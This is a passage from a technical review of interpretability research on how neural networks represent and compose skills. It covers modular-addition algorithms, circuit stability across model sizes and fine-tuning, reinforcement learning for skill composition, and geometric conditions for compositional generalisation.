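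The Clock algorithm, which is the Fourier-based method mentioned at the start, adds the two angles. It gives each candidate answer *c* the score

cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is highest when c = a + b. The Pizza algorithm instead averages the two points and works out which slice of the circle contains the midpoint. Its score is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. On an ordinary clock face of radius 1, it is 0.97 for 1 + 2 and 0.26 for 1 + 6. For 1 + 7 it is zero, because the numbers are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre, which belongs to no slice. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so two numbers that are opposite on one circle can be close on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, its accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles,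 its accuracy was 91.4%, while a Clock network was fully accurate.

The algorithm a network learned depended on its architecture. Zhong and colleagues blended each network's attention with a constant pattern in different proportions. Networks with mostly normal attention learned Clock, which requires multiplication, an operation that attention can perform. Networks with mostly constant attention learned Pizza. Wider networks needed a larger share of normal attention to learn Clock, so widening a network could be enough to change its algorithm. About 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, compared with only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The Clock and Pizza networks in the main comparison all had perfect accuracy on held-out sums, so their answers could not be used to distinguish them.

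Whether these count as different algorithms depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found that both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a method for identifying a number from several partial clues. Each group of neurons favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, such as every fourth number, and the groups' combined output singles out the right one. At this level, Clock and Pizza are two ways of computing each group's contribution. The claim that "the algorithm persists" is therefore vague unless it specifies which steps have to match. Tigges and colleagues tested fairly coarse steps, and two models could both copy a name from one position to another while computing the details differently.

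The Pythia models also share an architecture and a training recipe. The results on modular addition suggest that some of their consistency may come from that recipe, and Tigges and colleagues say that studying one model family is not enough to answer the question.

### Recurring components in OLMo

Li and Subramani's results for OLMo-2-1B seem at first to conflict with the idea that the algorithm is stable. They examined ten checkpoints saved over about 4 trillion tokens of training, more than ten times as much text as Pythia was trained on. They measured reuse across each task's examples as in their main experiments, but counted a component only if it appeared in at least 95% of the examples' circuits, rather than at least half.

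Reuse peaked within the first 32 billion tokens, at 44% to 67% depending on the task. It then fell, mostly between 76 and 399 billion tokens. For the rest of the main training stage, reuse was 19% to 26% on the names task and lower on the others, sometimes dropping to zero on some of them.

Tigges and colleagues found one circuit per task at each point in training, using all the examples together, and asked whether its steps persisted over time. Li and Subramani instead asked whether different examples used the same components at a single point in training. Recurrence would fall if a model started using different mover heads for different names, even if every example still went through the same steps.

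The early peak is also weak evidence about strategy, because OLMo was still near chance on most of the tasks. The names task gives the clearest evidence that a circuit can stay important while recurrence falls. On that task, a larger version of the recurring circuit, drawn from the top 30% of components instead of the top 10%, remained necessary from 9 billion tokens to the end of the main stage. Removing it eliminated 50 to 70 percentage points more of the model's normal performance than removing random components did.

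That excess fell to between 9 and 13 points after a short final stage of training on selected data. The model might have changed its strategy or acquired backup components, but its accuracy on the task had also changed. Testing the individual steps, as Tigges and colleagues did in Pythia, would help distinguish these explanations.

### Does size bring recombination?

The tasks in the Pythia comparison were easy enough for small models. On harder problems, a small network may memorise cases that a larger one solves by combining parts. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, studied this in ordinary feedforward networks. They generated tasks from a stock of modules, each of which was a weight matrix Θₖ. A task blended a few of them:

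f(x) = Ω · ReLU(Σₖ zₖΘₖx),

where zₖ is the weight of module *k* in the blend and Ω is an output matrix common to all tasks. With 16 modules, three per task and six possible weights for each, there are more than 120,000 tasks. The network received an input *x* and a description of the task, and had to produce the right output for blends that were missing from its training.

Performance on held-out tasks improved with the number of training tasks and, given enough of those, with the width and depth of the network. Redhardt and colleagues offer a reason why larger networks didn't just memorise the training tasks, which their size could have made easier. They proved that a network can approximate the whole family of tasks with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules, whereas the number of combinations to memorise grows exponentially with the number of modules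 per task. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find such a compact solution.

The parts of the task also became easier to decode in networks that generalised. In one version, the task description consisted of worked examples. A linear decoder could recover the modules from the network's third hidden layer (R² of 0.90) but not from the examples themselves (−0.23, worse than always guessing the average). This network scored 0.97 on held-out tasks. When the description listed the modules directly, networks that failed to generalise lost this information in their deeper layers, so having separate parts in the input was not enough for generalisation. Decodability also correlated with success in four image generators that had to combine several concepts in a picture. All this evidence comes from decoding, not from interventions.

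More training data helped only if it covered the right combinations. Every module had to appear in training, and no group of modules could appear only with each other. If modules 1 to 8 never occur together with modules 9 to 16, several rules fit all the training tasks but disagree about tasks that mix the two groups. Modules that appeared rarely also caused failures. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) reached a similar conclusion for vision models, where the diversity of the data mattered and quantity alone was not enough.

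Earlier results with pretrained language models were mixed. In *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, Qiu, Shaw and colleagues tested models with up to 540 billion parameters on translating new kinds of sentence into formal expressions. According to *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023), larger models did no better, or even did worse, when the researchers fine-tuned all their weights. Models that learned from examples in the prompt improved with size, but smaller fine-tuned models still beat them. The models date from 2022, and the tests measured only their answers.

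### The largest models tested

Researchers have tested the internals of smaller models. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) studies Qwen3-VL models, which process both images and text, with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. It searches for attention heads separately in each model, so it doesn't have to match units between models. It runs its language tasks only on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

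Published circuit analyses of single models go up to at least 70 billion parameters. In a 2023 study cited by Venkatesh, Tom Lieberum and colleagues applied standard methods to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. The methods still worked, but the researchers only partly understood what the components they found represented. Todd and colleagues also studied function vectors in models of up to 70 billion parameters.

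## Does fine-tuning keep a model's internal strategy?

A model and its fine-tuned copy have matching heads, unlike models of different sizes, so researchers can run the same circuit in both or copy an activation from one into the other. These comparisons have given different answers, partly because fine-tuning can change a strategy in several ways.

### Three possible outcomes

If a model performs a task with a known circuit, fine-tuning could strengthen that circuit, so that the same attention heads perform the same functions more reliably. It could also rewire the circuit, keeping most of the heads but changing which ones pass information to which. Or a new mechanism could take over, in which case the old one may disappear, or may keep running while a later part of the model changes its output or does not use it.

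Each outcome predicts something different.

| Outcome | Ablating the old circuit in the tuned model | Copying activations between the two models | Training again on the old task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened | New performance collapses | Activations from the tuned model improve the original | Little to relearn |
| Rewired | Performance falls, but the old connections alone can't support it | Limited benefit, because later heads use the activations differently | Partial relearning |
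| Replaced | Little effect | No useful effect | As slow as for a model that never had the ability |
| Covered | Ablating the cover instead brings the old behaviour back | Middle-layer activations still carry the old answer | Fast recovery |

Real results can be harder to interpret, because backup heads can hide the effect of an ablation and fine-tuning can do several of these things at once.

### Objects in boxes

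The best-known evidence for strengthening comes from *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024), which studied Llama-7B, a language model released in 2023. The model received descriptions of seven boxes, such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", followed by "Box F contains the" to complete. The paper compared Llama-7B with Vicuna, a version fine-tuned on conversations with users, and with Goat and FLoat, two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic. Goat's training used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, while FLoat's changed the original weights directly.

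The team used path patching to find a circuit of 72 heads in Llama. They then kept those heads and all the MLP blocks in each model, and replaced the output of every other head with its average. Faithfulness is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's.

| Model | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, 72 heads | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
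| Goat | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random sets of heads scored about zero, so the old circuit survived fine-tuning. The same 72 heads also became more accurate after arithmetic training, but this accounts for less than half of the improvement in Goat and FLoat. When the team searched those two models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all of the original 72.

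The heads also kept their functions. In all four models, the circuit finds an object by its position in the list. Some heads detect the position, others pass it to the end of the prompt, and a third group, the value fetchers, uses it to look up the object. To test this, Prakash and colleagues ran a prompt that asked about the first box and patched in the position heads' activations from another prompt that asked about the third. The model then tended to name the third object in the original prompt's list. The heads that fine-tuning had added to the circuit did the same jobs as the old ones.

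To find the source of the improvement, the researchers copied head outputs from Goat and FLoat into Llama while all the models processed the same prompt. Copying the value fetchers' outputs was enough to raise Llama to the tuned models' accuracy, and copying the outputs of the heads that pass on the position also helped considerably. The models must therefore still encode this information in compatible ways. But the experiment doesn't show that the value fetchers themselves improved most, because they come last in the circuit and their outputs include any improvement from earlier steps.

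### A cover over an old ability

Fine-tuning can also make an ability seem to disappear. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to count how often a given letter occurred in a string, then fine-tuned them to count only the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string contained exactly one more b than a, so a model could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one.

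Models that had rarely counted b's in pretraining took this shortcut. They failed on strings where it didn't work, and they stopped giving correct answers when asked to count a's. Yet a linear probe could still read the number of a's from their activations. After fine-tuning with a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's and damaged the new ability. Jain and colleagues call such a small, local change a wrapper. If *f* is the old ability and *g* the wrapper, the tuned model computes g(f(x)), so fine-tuning has reused the old ability by composing it with a new part.

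The evidence from further training was weaker in this case. Models that had rarely counted b's in pretraining needed about 3,000 steps to relearn counting a's, compared with 4,500 for a control model that had never learned it. Models that had often counted b's in pretraining relearned it in 100 to 1,000 steps.

The team also fine-tuned models that wrote short children's stories to stop including plot twists. With one method, the share of stories with a twist fell to 12%. After 30 steps of training to write twists again, it rose to 44% or 56%, depending on the learning rate used in the earlier fine-tuning. A control model that had never seen twists in pretraining also started at 12% but reached only 31%. After 3,000 steps, the models differed little. Jain and colleagues warn that if safety training works like a wrapper, later fine-tuning on an apparently unrelated task could remove it by accident.

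Fine-tuning did not always produce a wrapper. The researchers also built a transformer by hand to count a's, so they could see from its attention which letter it was counting. Fine-tuning shifted the model's attention to b's only when the learning rate was higher and the data offered no shortcut.

### Same heads, different connections

Llama could already track objects in boxes fairly well before fine-tuning. By contrast, in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) chose five kinds of mathematical problem that a model could not do well. Before fine-tuning, Pythia-1.4B solved 16% to 40% of the problems, depending on the task. After fine-tuning on each task with LoRA, it solved 80% to 99%.

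At each of several points during fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues used EAP-IG to find the 5% of connections between components that mattered most. They measured change by

rate = average over successive checkpoints of (number of items that changed / number in the initial circuit),

where the items are either components or connections. Connections changed two to three times as fast as components. In addition and subtraction, new components appeared mostly in the middle and later layers, and the changes in connections were concentrated in the middle ones. The early layers changed little. For the other tasks, the circuits made more use of the later layers. The rate of change fell as accuracy improved, and two larger models, with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, also changed more in their connections than in their components.

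The measure exaggerates the contrast between stable components and changed connections, which looks like rewiring. A component stays in the circuit as long as one of its connections does. If nine of a head's ten connections were replaced by nine others, the list of components might not change at all. A connection also counts as new if its score rose only from just below the 5% cutoff to just above it.

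It is also unclear what strategy the initial circuits represented. They closely matched the outputs of the untuned model, which got most answers wrong, so they may not have contained a method for solving the problem. Unlike Prakash and colleagues, the researchers did not test what individual heads did before and after fine-tuning, so some heads could have kept their functions while their connections changed.

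### Combining the circuits of two subtasks

Wang and colleagues also asked whether the circuit for a compositional task could be predicted from the circuits for its parts. They used two-step calculations such as (61 − 45) × 45. They merged the circuit for addition and subtraction with the one for multiplication and division, then compared the result with the circuit for the two-step task. Of the 100 most important connections in each, 69 were the same. By comparison, the circuits for the two subtasks shared 51 of their top 100 connections.

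The overlap is substantial, but the comparison doesn't show that composition explains it. The merged circuit draws on two tasks, so its connections are selected from a larger set of important ones. A better control would merge the circuits of two unrelated arithmetic tasks.

The team then used the merged circuit to choose which five layers should get more trainable parameters during fine-tuning on the two-step task. The untuned model solved 0.9% of these problems. Fine-tuning raised this to 65.5% with layers chosen from the merged circuit, 67.2% with layers chosen from the two-step task's own circuit, and 62.3% with random layers. The merged circuit was therefore somewhat useful for choosing layers. But every fine-tuned model was trained on two-step problems, so the experiment did not test whether the model could combine the steps by itself.

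### Phi-4 before and after reasoning training

Circuit comparisons work best on short prompts with one-word answers. For long solutions, Lippl and colleagues compared how often Phi-4 and Phi-4-Reasoning used each of the steps they had found by clustering activations. For each response, they calculated the share of tokens that belonged to each cluster. If *f* and *g* are two such lists of shares, the distance between them is

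χ(f, g) = Σᵢ (fᵢ − gᵢ)² / (fᵢ + gᵢ).

The denominator gives more weight to changes in rare steps. For example, a rise from 1% to 5% adds about seven times as much to the distance as a rise from 20% to 24%. To show which model used a particular step more, the researchers gave that step's term in the sum a positive or negative sign.

On the travelling salesperson problem, Phi-4's responses fell into two distinct groups. In one it tried to search every route, and in the other it guessed a route at random and did not try to improve it. Phi-4-Reasoning's responses were much more alike, often starting from a nearest-neighbour route and then comparing alternatives. One cluster for comparing and verifying routes occurred almost exclusively in Phi-4-Reasoning's responses. On the AIME mathematics problems, a cluster for checking a claim or considering another approach also occurred almost exclusively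 in that model's responses.

The models also differed on the other tasks. In logic puzzles, Phi-4 tended to try setting variables to true or false, while Phi-4-Reasoning more often worked out what would follow if a whole clause were true. In route-finding problems, Phi-4 was more likely than Phi-4-Reasoning to use breadth-first search, which explores all the nearest locations before moving further out.

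Several findings suggest that Phi-4-Reasoning mostly uses steps Phi-4 already had, in a new mixture. Both models looked up distances and generated routes. Phi-4 also used the nearest-neighbour method more often when the problem had 9 or 13 cities instead of 6. As described earlier, adding certain vectors to Phi-4 could make it produce more nearest-neighbour routes and more comparisons. A step that rarely appears in a model's normal responses may therefore still be available to it.

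However, these results cannot show whether fine-tuning changed the circuits that carry out the steps. The clusters came from Phi-4's activations even for Phi-4-Reasoning's responses, so this analysis never compared Phi-4-Reasoning's own activations with Phi-4's. Phi-4-Reasoning could have learned a new way to check a route, and the check would look the same in this analysis if it was written in similar words. Copying activations between the models, as Prakash and colleagues did, would test this more directly.

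### Choosing between known strategies

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches models to combine skills in new ways or only makes them use existing strategies more often.

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) found clear evidence of selection in a small Qwen model trained on arithmetic with 11 symbols in place of numbers. In some problems the model had to find the result of a series of operations, and in others it had to find the starting value from the result. It could work forwards through the operations or backwards from the result. Supervised training taught one or both of these strategies on problems with two to five operations, and reinforcement learning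 then used problems with six to nine.

| Strategies in the worked solutions | Accuracy on longer problems before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model with both strategies at first picked between them at random. Within about 40 steps of reinforcement learning, it learned to match the strategy to the problem. Training also improved the strategies. The backwards-only model went from 39% to 96% on problems that asked for the starting value, but stayed at about 12% on the others. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategies emerge.

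They also tested composition with chains of three to five problems, where each answer fed into the next. Reinforcement learning helped if the worked solutions had included chains of two. Otherwise it did not help, even though the model could solve the individual problems.

### Learning to combine skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, reached a different conclusion. They taught a model functions that transform strings of text, then trained it with reinforcement learning on combinations of these functions. The model learned to handle new combinations, including longer ones than those in its training. It could also combine skills in a second task after learning only that task's individual skills. Training the model to predict the next token on the same data produced neither result.

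In most other studies, practising the parts separately also wasn't enough. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models to insert and delete items in data structures such as lists and search trees. Reinforcement learning on single operations did little or nothing to improve performance on mixed sequences of insertions and deletions. Training on the sequences did improve it, and worked about as well for single operations as training on those alone. Part of this advantage may come from extra practice, because both groups trained for the same number of steps but a sequence contains several operations. *OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar failure in mathematics, where models often scored above 69% on two separate skills but usually could not solve problems that required both.

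Training on combinations of problems carries over to larger combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion parameters scored 69%, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on single problems. One with 30 billion scored 78%, compared with 58%. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) examined the structure of combinations in a game where the model has to reach a target number by arithmetic, representing each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. Models generalised to tree shapes absent from training, but they learned shallow, balanced trees first and continued to struggle with trees that were deepest on the right.

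### Is supervised training just memorisation?

He and colleagues also gave a model worked solutions to the mixed sequences. It did well on sequences of the lengths it trained on but much worse on longer ones, where reinforcement learning held up better. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, similarly conclude that supervised training leads to memorisation. Their questions required a model to combine facts it had learned in training with facts in the prompt. For example, the prompt might name a magazine's editor, and the model would have to recall the editor's business partner.

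| Supervised training | Familiar sequences of relations | New sequences of familiar relations | Sequences with an unfamiliar relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two skills separately | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| The combined task | 90% | 76% | 18% |

The model trained on the combined task scored 76% on the test of compositional generalisation (the middle column), which doesn't look like pure memorisation. Cheng and colleagues emphasise the fall from 90% to 18%, but the 18% in the last column is for relations that had not appeared in any training question.

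Reinforcement learning on the combined task helped most when the model had first learned both skills separately. Models that had learned only one of the skills did not generalise well. Reinforcement learning barely improved models that had trained directly on the combined task. Models that had learned the skills separately did better with unfamiliar relations, whatever the amount of data.

This seems to contradict Krishnamurthy and colleagues, whose model needed examples of composition before reinforcement learning could improve it. The difference may come from how often each model succeeded at the start. Both studies used a method that compares several attempts at the same problem and learns from differences in their rewards. If one attempt in ten succeeds, a group of eight has a 57% chance of including a success, but if one in a thousand succeeds, the chance is below 1% and the model has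 almost nothing to learn from. The model that had learned Cheng and colleagues' two skills could already answer 24% to 35% of the combined questions. In the symbol arithmetic, a guess is right about 9% of the time, but rewarding lucky guesses doesn't teach the model to link one answer to the next problem.

The result also depends on what the model learned in pretraining. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes a transformer that learned simple rules for rewriting strings of symbols. Reinforcement learning first made the individual rules more reliable, then produced procedures that combined several of them. Training on the model's own successful attempts improved performance early, but the gains soon levelled off and the training produced many invalid shortcuts. Combined procedures emerged only if pretraining had taught the rules and also organised them into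 suitable sequences.

These studies measured answers and written steps, so they show when training leads to new combinations, but not whether the model combines old circuits or builds new ones.

### How far is the new data from the old?

Studies reach different conclusions about fine-tuning partly because the original models differed in how much they could already do. Llama solved 66% of the box problems before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning strengthened its circuit. Pythia initially failed at most of its mathematical problems, and fine-tuning changed its connections considerably. In the letter-counting models, the result depended on how often the model had counted b's in pretraining. If it had done so often, fine-tuning used that ability; otherwise, the model learned a shortcut that masked its ability to count a's.

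Only Jain and colleagues varied pretraining experience while keeping the task the same. The box and mathematics studies also differed in their models, tuning data and methods for finding circuits. For example, Goat and FLoat improved at the box task after fine-tuning on arithmetic, while Wang and colleagues tested Pythia on the same kind of problem it was tuned on. These differences could explain some of why fine-tuning appeared to strengthen circuits in some studies and rewire them in others.

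Wang and colleagues' addition and subtraction problems would allow a cleaner comparison. Before fine-tuning, Pythia's accuracy was 47% with numbers up to 100 and 10% with numbers up to 500. If unfamiliar tasks cause more rewiring, the circuits should change more as the numbers get larger. They report that the connections in the tuned circuits became more concentrated, but this describes the final circuits, not how much they changed. Copying head outputs between the tuned and untuned models at each range would show whether the heads kept their functions.

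## Does geometry predict success on new combinations?

An internal structure is most useful to an engineer if it predicts how a network will perform on untried combinations. Geometry did this to some extent in Riveland and Pouget's recurrent networks. There is also a proof that, under certain conditions, reliable generalisation requires the representations of parts to add together and to be orthogonal. But a comparison of 26 vision models found almost no relationship between geometry and a compositional ability. The proof and the comparison are compatible because "geometry" and "compositional" mean different things in each.

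### Three requirements

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, start from success and work backwards. They assume an encoder that turns each image into a vector and then stays fixed. A separate linear readout for each variable, such as colour or shape, learns from some of the combinations and has to classify all of them. They make three demands:

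- The space must have room for every combination, so that for any colour and shape there is some vector that the readouts would classify that way.
- Readouts trained on any permitted set of combinations must be right about all the others.
- Readouts trained on different permitted sets must assign the same probabilities to every input.

Uselis and colleagues call the last requirement stability. "Readout agreement" is a clearer name, because the requirement does not concern whether a structure survives fine-tuning or a change in model size.

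The proof covers variables with two values each, so *k* variables give 2ᵏ combinations. It considers two families of training sets. The first contains every set of 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, which is one more than half. The second contains every set made of one combination and the *k* others that differ from it in a single variable. With two variables, such as colour and shape, both families contain every set of three of the four combinations.

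The readouts learn by gradient descent on cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. When a flat boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent gradually turns the readout's boundary towards the one with the maximum margin. The proof uses the maximum-margin boundary, scaled so that the nearest examples score +1 and −1.

### Why the parts have to add

Four objects are enough to show how the proof works. Let red and square count as +1, and blue and circle as −1.

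1. Train the colour readout on the red circle, the blue circle and the blue square. The red circle is the only red example, so it must be the nearest one on its side and score exactly +1. Every object is the only example of its colour in some permitted training set. Because all the sets produce the same readout, every red object scores exactly +1 and every blue object exactly −1. The same goes for shape.
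2. The colour readout points along the shortest line between the red circle and the blue examples. That line ends at the blue circle, at the blue square or somewhere between them. Following it from the red circle can therefore raise the shape score or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it.
3. Now train on the blue circle, the red circle and the red square. The shortest line runs from the blue circle to a point on the red side, and following it also cannot lower the shape score. But the readout is the same as before, so this is the same displacement in the opposite direction. If one raised the shape score, the other would have to lower it. Neither can change it, so both lines simply join the two circles.
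4. The same argument applies to the squares. Going from blue to red is therefore the same displacement for circles and squares, and the four points form a parallelogram. That displacement doesn't change the shape score, and the shape readout points along the displacement from circle to square, so the two displacements are perpendicular.

Conversely, if the parts add and are orthogonal, any permitted training set gives the right readout. The shortest distance between red and blue is then between two objects that differ only in colour, so the readout needs just one such pair. There are 2ᵏ⁻¹ such pairs, so any set of 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations contains both members of at least one pair.

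The vectors need at least *k* dimensions to distinguish the values of *k* variables in every combination, however many values each variable has. For example, three straight boundaries divide a plane into at most seven regions, but three two-valued variables have eight combinations.

### Right answers from a bent square

A network can classify new combinations correctly without this geometry, although the title says that compositional generalisation "requires" it. In the bent square from earlier, three neurons represent each object as (a, b, c·ab), and the parts don't add exactly when *c* is 0.5. Working through all four sets of three objects shows that the colour and shape readouts always classify the fourth correctly.

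The only requirement not met is that the readouts agree. A colour readout trained without the red square gives the red circle a score of 1, while one trained without the red circle gives it 0.6, although both classify it as red. Requiring agreement therefore strengthens the conclusion from "the boundary falls in the right place" to "the parts add and are orthogonal". Uselis and colleagues make a related point with arrangements that linear readouts classify perfectly even though a sum of parts describes them poorly.

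They defend the demand as an idealisation, since a model is fragile if its confidence depends on which valid examples it was trained on. That is reasonable, but the theorem then describes only ideal generalisers. A model whose geometry departs slightly from the prediction may still answer every question correctly. The theorem also assumes that only the readout is retrained, whereas in practice developers train the encoder too, usually once and on one dataset.

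### What a compositional representation still cannot do

All this concerns tasks that involve naming the parts. Other tasks depend on the parts jointly, and a well-organised representation can fail at them. Samuel Lippl and Kim Stachenfeld analysed such tasks in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (2024), using kernel models. These amount to linear readouts from a fixed representation, and their predictions depend only on how similar a new input is to each training input. Lippl and Stachenfeld assumed that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share.

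Such a model learns one value for each part and one for each combination of parts that occurred in training, and its output can only be the sum of the values that apply. If red squares never occurred in training, the model has no value for the pair, so its output for a red square is the value of "red" plus the value of "square".

This rules out some simple inferences. Suppose a model learns which items belong together, where A, B and C form one group and D, E and F another. It sees some pairs in training but not A–C, D–F, A–F or D–C. It should answer yes to the first two and no to the last two. If it scores each of these pairs by adding a value for the first item to a value for the second, the scores for A–C and D–F have the same total as those for A–F and D–C. The first two scores therefore can't both be above the threshold while the last two are both below it. This means the model can't,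 in general, infer that A goes with C after learning that A goes with B and B with C.

The theory also clarifies what nonlinear mixed selectivity does for generalisation. Imagine one neuron for each colour, one for each shape and one for each combination, and let *m* be the share of the squared length of every activity vector that comes from the combination neurons. A readout has to learn prices that are the sum of a price for the colour (red 3, blue 1) and a price for the shape (circle 1, square 2). It trains on the red circle (4), the blue circle (2) and the blue square (3), starting from zero weights. With s = (1 − m)/2, its price for the red square is

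s(4 + 3 − 2s · 2) / (1 − 2s²).

| Share from combination neurons (m) | Price given to the red square (correct: 5) | Colour score for the red square (correct: +1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 3.18 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 1.71 | 0.14 |

During training, the combination neurons learn part of each price, and that part is lost when a new combination activates a different neuron. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. The last column shows a readout trained to output +1 for red and −1 for blue. Its score also shrinks but keeps the right sign, so an amount of mixing that makes a quantity estimate badly wrong can still allow correct classification.

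Mixing doesn't help the "exactly one is 1" readout with a new combination either. If it trains on every object except the red square, it gets the red square wrong for every *m* below 1, because the values it learned for "red" and "square" both favour a response.

Lippl and Stachenfeld identify a second failure, a shortcut bias, in which a model relies on parts that happen to predict the answer in the training set. They found that convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers behaved much as the theory predicts on similar tasks. The theory assumes fixed representations, but these networks can change theirs during training, so it is a useful guide to their behavior but does not set absolute limits on it.

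### Pretrained vision models

Uselis and colleagues looked for the predicted geometry in CLIP and SigLIP models, which learn by matching images to captions, and in DINO models, which learn from images alone. They used three sets of images with known variables, including dSprites, which contains simple shapes that vary in shape, size, orientation, colour, and horizontal and vertical position. To estimate the contribution of a given value, such as "square", they averaged the vectors of all images with that value. Then they kept only the directions that linear probes use, rescaled them to equal variance, and measured how much of the variation in the resulting vectors a sum of these contributions explained.

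The rescaling made a large difference in one constructed example. A representation had no information about the second of two variables, but a sum of parts still explained 99% of its variance because the first variable dominated. After rescaling, it explained 56%.

Current models have the predicted geometry only in part. In the pretrained models, a sum of parts explained about 40% to 60% of the variance, compared with 12% to 42% in an untrained model. The directions for different variables were fairly close to orthogonal, with an average absolute cosine of about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in the untrained model. However, random directions in a 768-dimensional space would be even closer to orthogonal, with an average of about 0.03.

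Uselis and colleagues trained probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on others. Models whose vectors were closer to a sum of parts scored higher on all three sets of images. The relationship also held when the probes were trained on from 0.1% to 99.9% of the combinations, although it flattened where most models scored almost perfectly.

Part of this correlation may come from the way it is measured, because the probes that determine the accuracy also determine which directions enter the geometric score. A poor probe picks out noisy directions, which are unlikely to fit a sum of parts. Consistent with this, a model's score rises when its probes get more training data, even though the model's vectors haven't changed. A separate test avoids the problem by replacing the trained probes with CLIP's own text vectors, such as the one for "A picture of a small object". The trend was the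 same, which makes it less likely to be a side effect of probe training.

The combinations in the main test were absent from the probes' training data, but the encoders may have been trained on them. The text-vector tests come closer to testing real novelty, because their image sets were released after the CLIP models and contain many odd pairings that are unlikely to have appeared in captions.

### Concepts that interfere

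If parts with orthogonal vectors combine reliably, combining parts with similar vectors should cause errors. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this idea to predict, before testing a language model on any combinations, which ones it would get wrong.

Their reasoning starts from superposition. A network can store more features than it has dimensions and still recover them exactly, as long as few are active at once and there is no noise. With noise, similar directions become a problem. If two features have directions with cosine ρ, separating them by a linear readout multiplies the variance of the noise by 1/(1 − ρ²), which is about 5 when ρ = 0.9. Lu and colleagues therefore gave each combination an interference score,

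interference = max over *i* of (1/n) Σ_{j≠i} |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|,

where a₁ to aₙ are the vectors for the concepts involved. The score is high if at least one concept has a vector similar to those of the others.

The first experiments used small transformers trained on commands from the SCAN benchmark. The models had 8 to 64 dimensions and were trained on 4% to 80% of the distinct training commands. The vector for each word was its average activation across the training commands that contained it. In models with a reasonable number of both successes and failures, new commands with more interference were more likely to fail.

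The effect was consistent but small. For individual commands, the correlation between interference and success ranged from −0.04 to −0.28, so interference explained at most about 8% of the variation. Interference was more useful for ranking commands. In one model that failed on 30% of commands, Lu and colleagues ranked the commands by interference and found that, on average, 46% of those flagged were real failures, compared with 30% for a random ranking.

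Interference usually predicted failure better than how often the words occurred in training or how often they occurred together. It also mostly predicted failure among commands with the same number of concepts. But much of what it captures seems to come from the training data. Lu and colleagues trained 75 models on identical data with different random starting points, then ranked the commands for each model using its own geometry and that of the other 74. When the 75 geometries were ordered from worst to best predictor, a model's own came 42nd on average, compared with 38th by chance. A model's own geometry therefore predicted its failures somewhat better, but most of the prediction would have worked with another model's vectors.

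They then tested pretrained language models on the two-step questions of Khandelwal and Pavlick, keeping only cases where the model could answer each step alone. To predict whether Llama-3.2-3B could give the birth year of the author of *1984*, they compared its activations for "author of *1984*" and "birth year of George Orwell". The model failed on 78% of the combined questions. Ranking by interference reached 87% on the same measure as before, and interference had a correlation of −0.21 with success on individual questions.

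This result depended on correcting for large clusters that the activations formed by topic and type of prompt. Lu and colleagues subtracted each cluster's average before measuring angles. Without that step, the correlation was +0.18, the opposite of the prediction. They give a good reason for the correction. Interference already predicted failure within each pair of clusters, and pooling the pairs hid the pattern. But they identified the clusters by inspecting plots, so someone applying the method to a new task would have to make the same judgement without knowing the answers.

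The method also worked for facts in other languages. Lu and colleagues compared a model's activation for an English prompt, such as "the capital of Spain is", with the main directions of its activations for text in the target language. In Llama-3.2-3B, the ranking beat chance in every language tested. In Qwen2.5-14B, it beat chance in every language except Chinese, possibly because the model had enough Chinese training data to store facts directly in Chinese.

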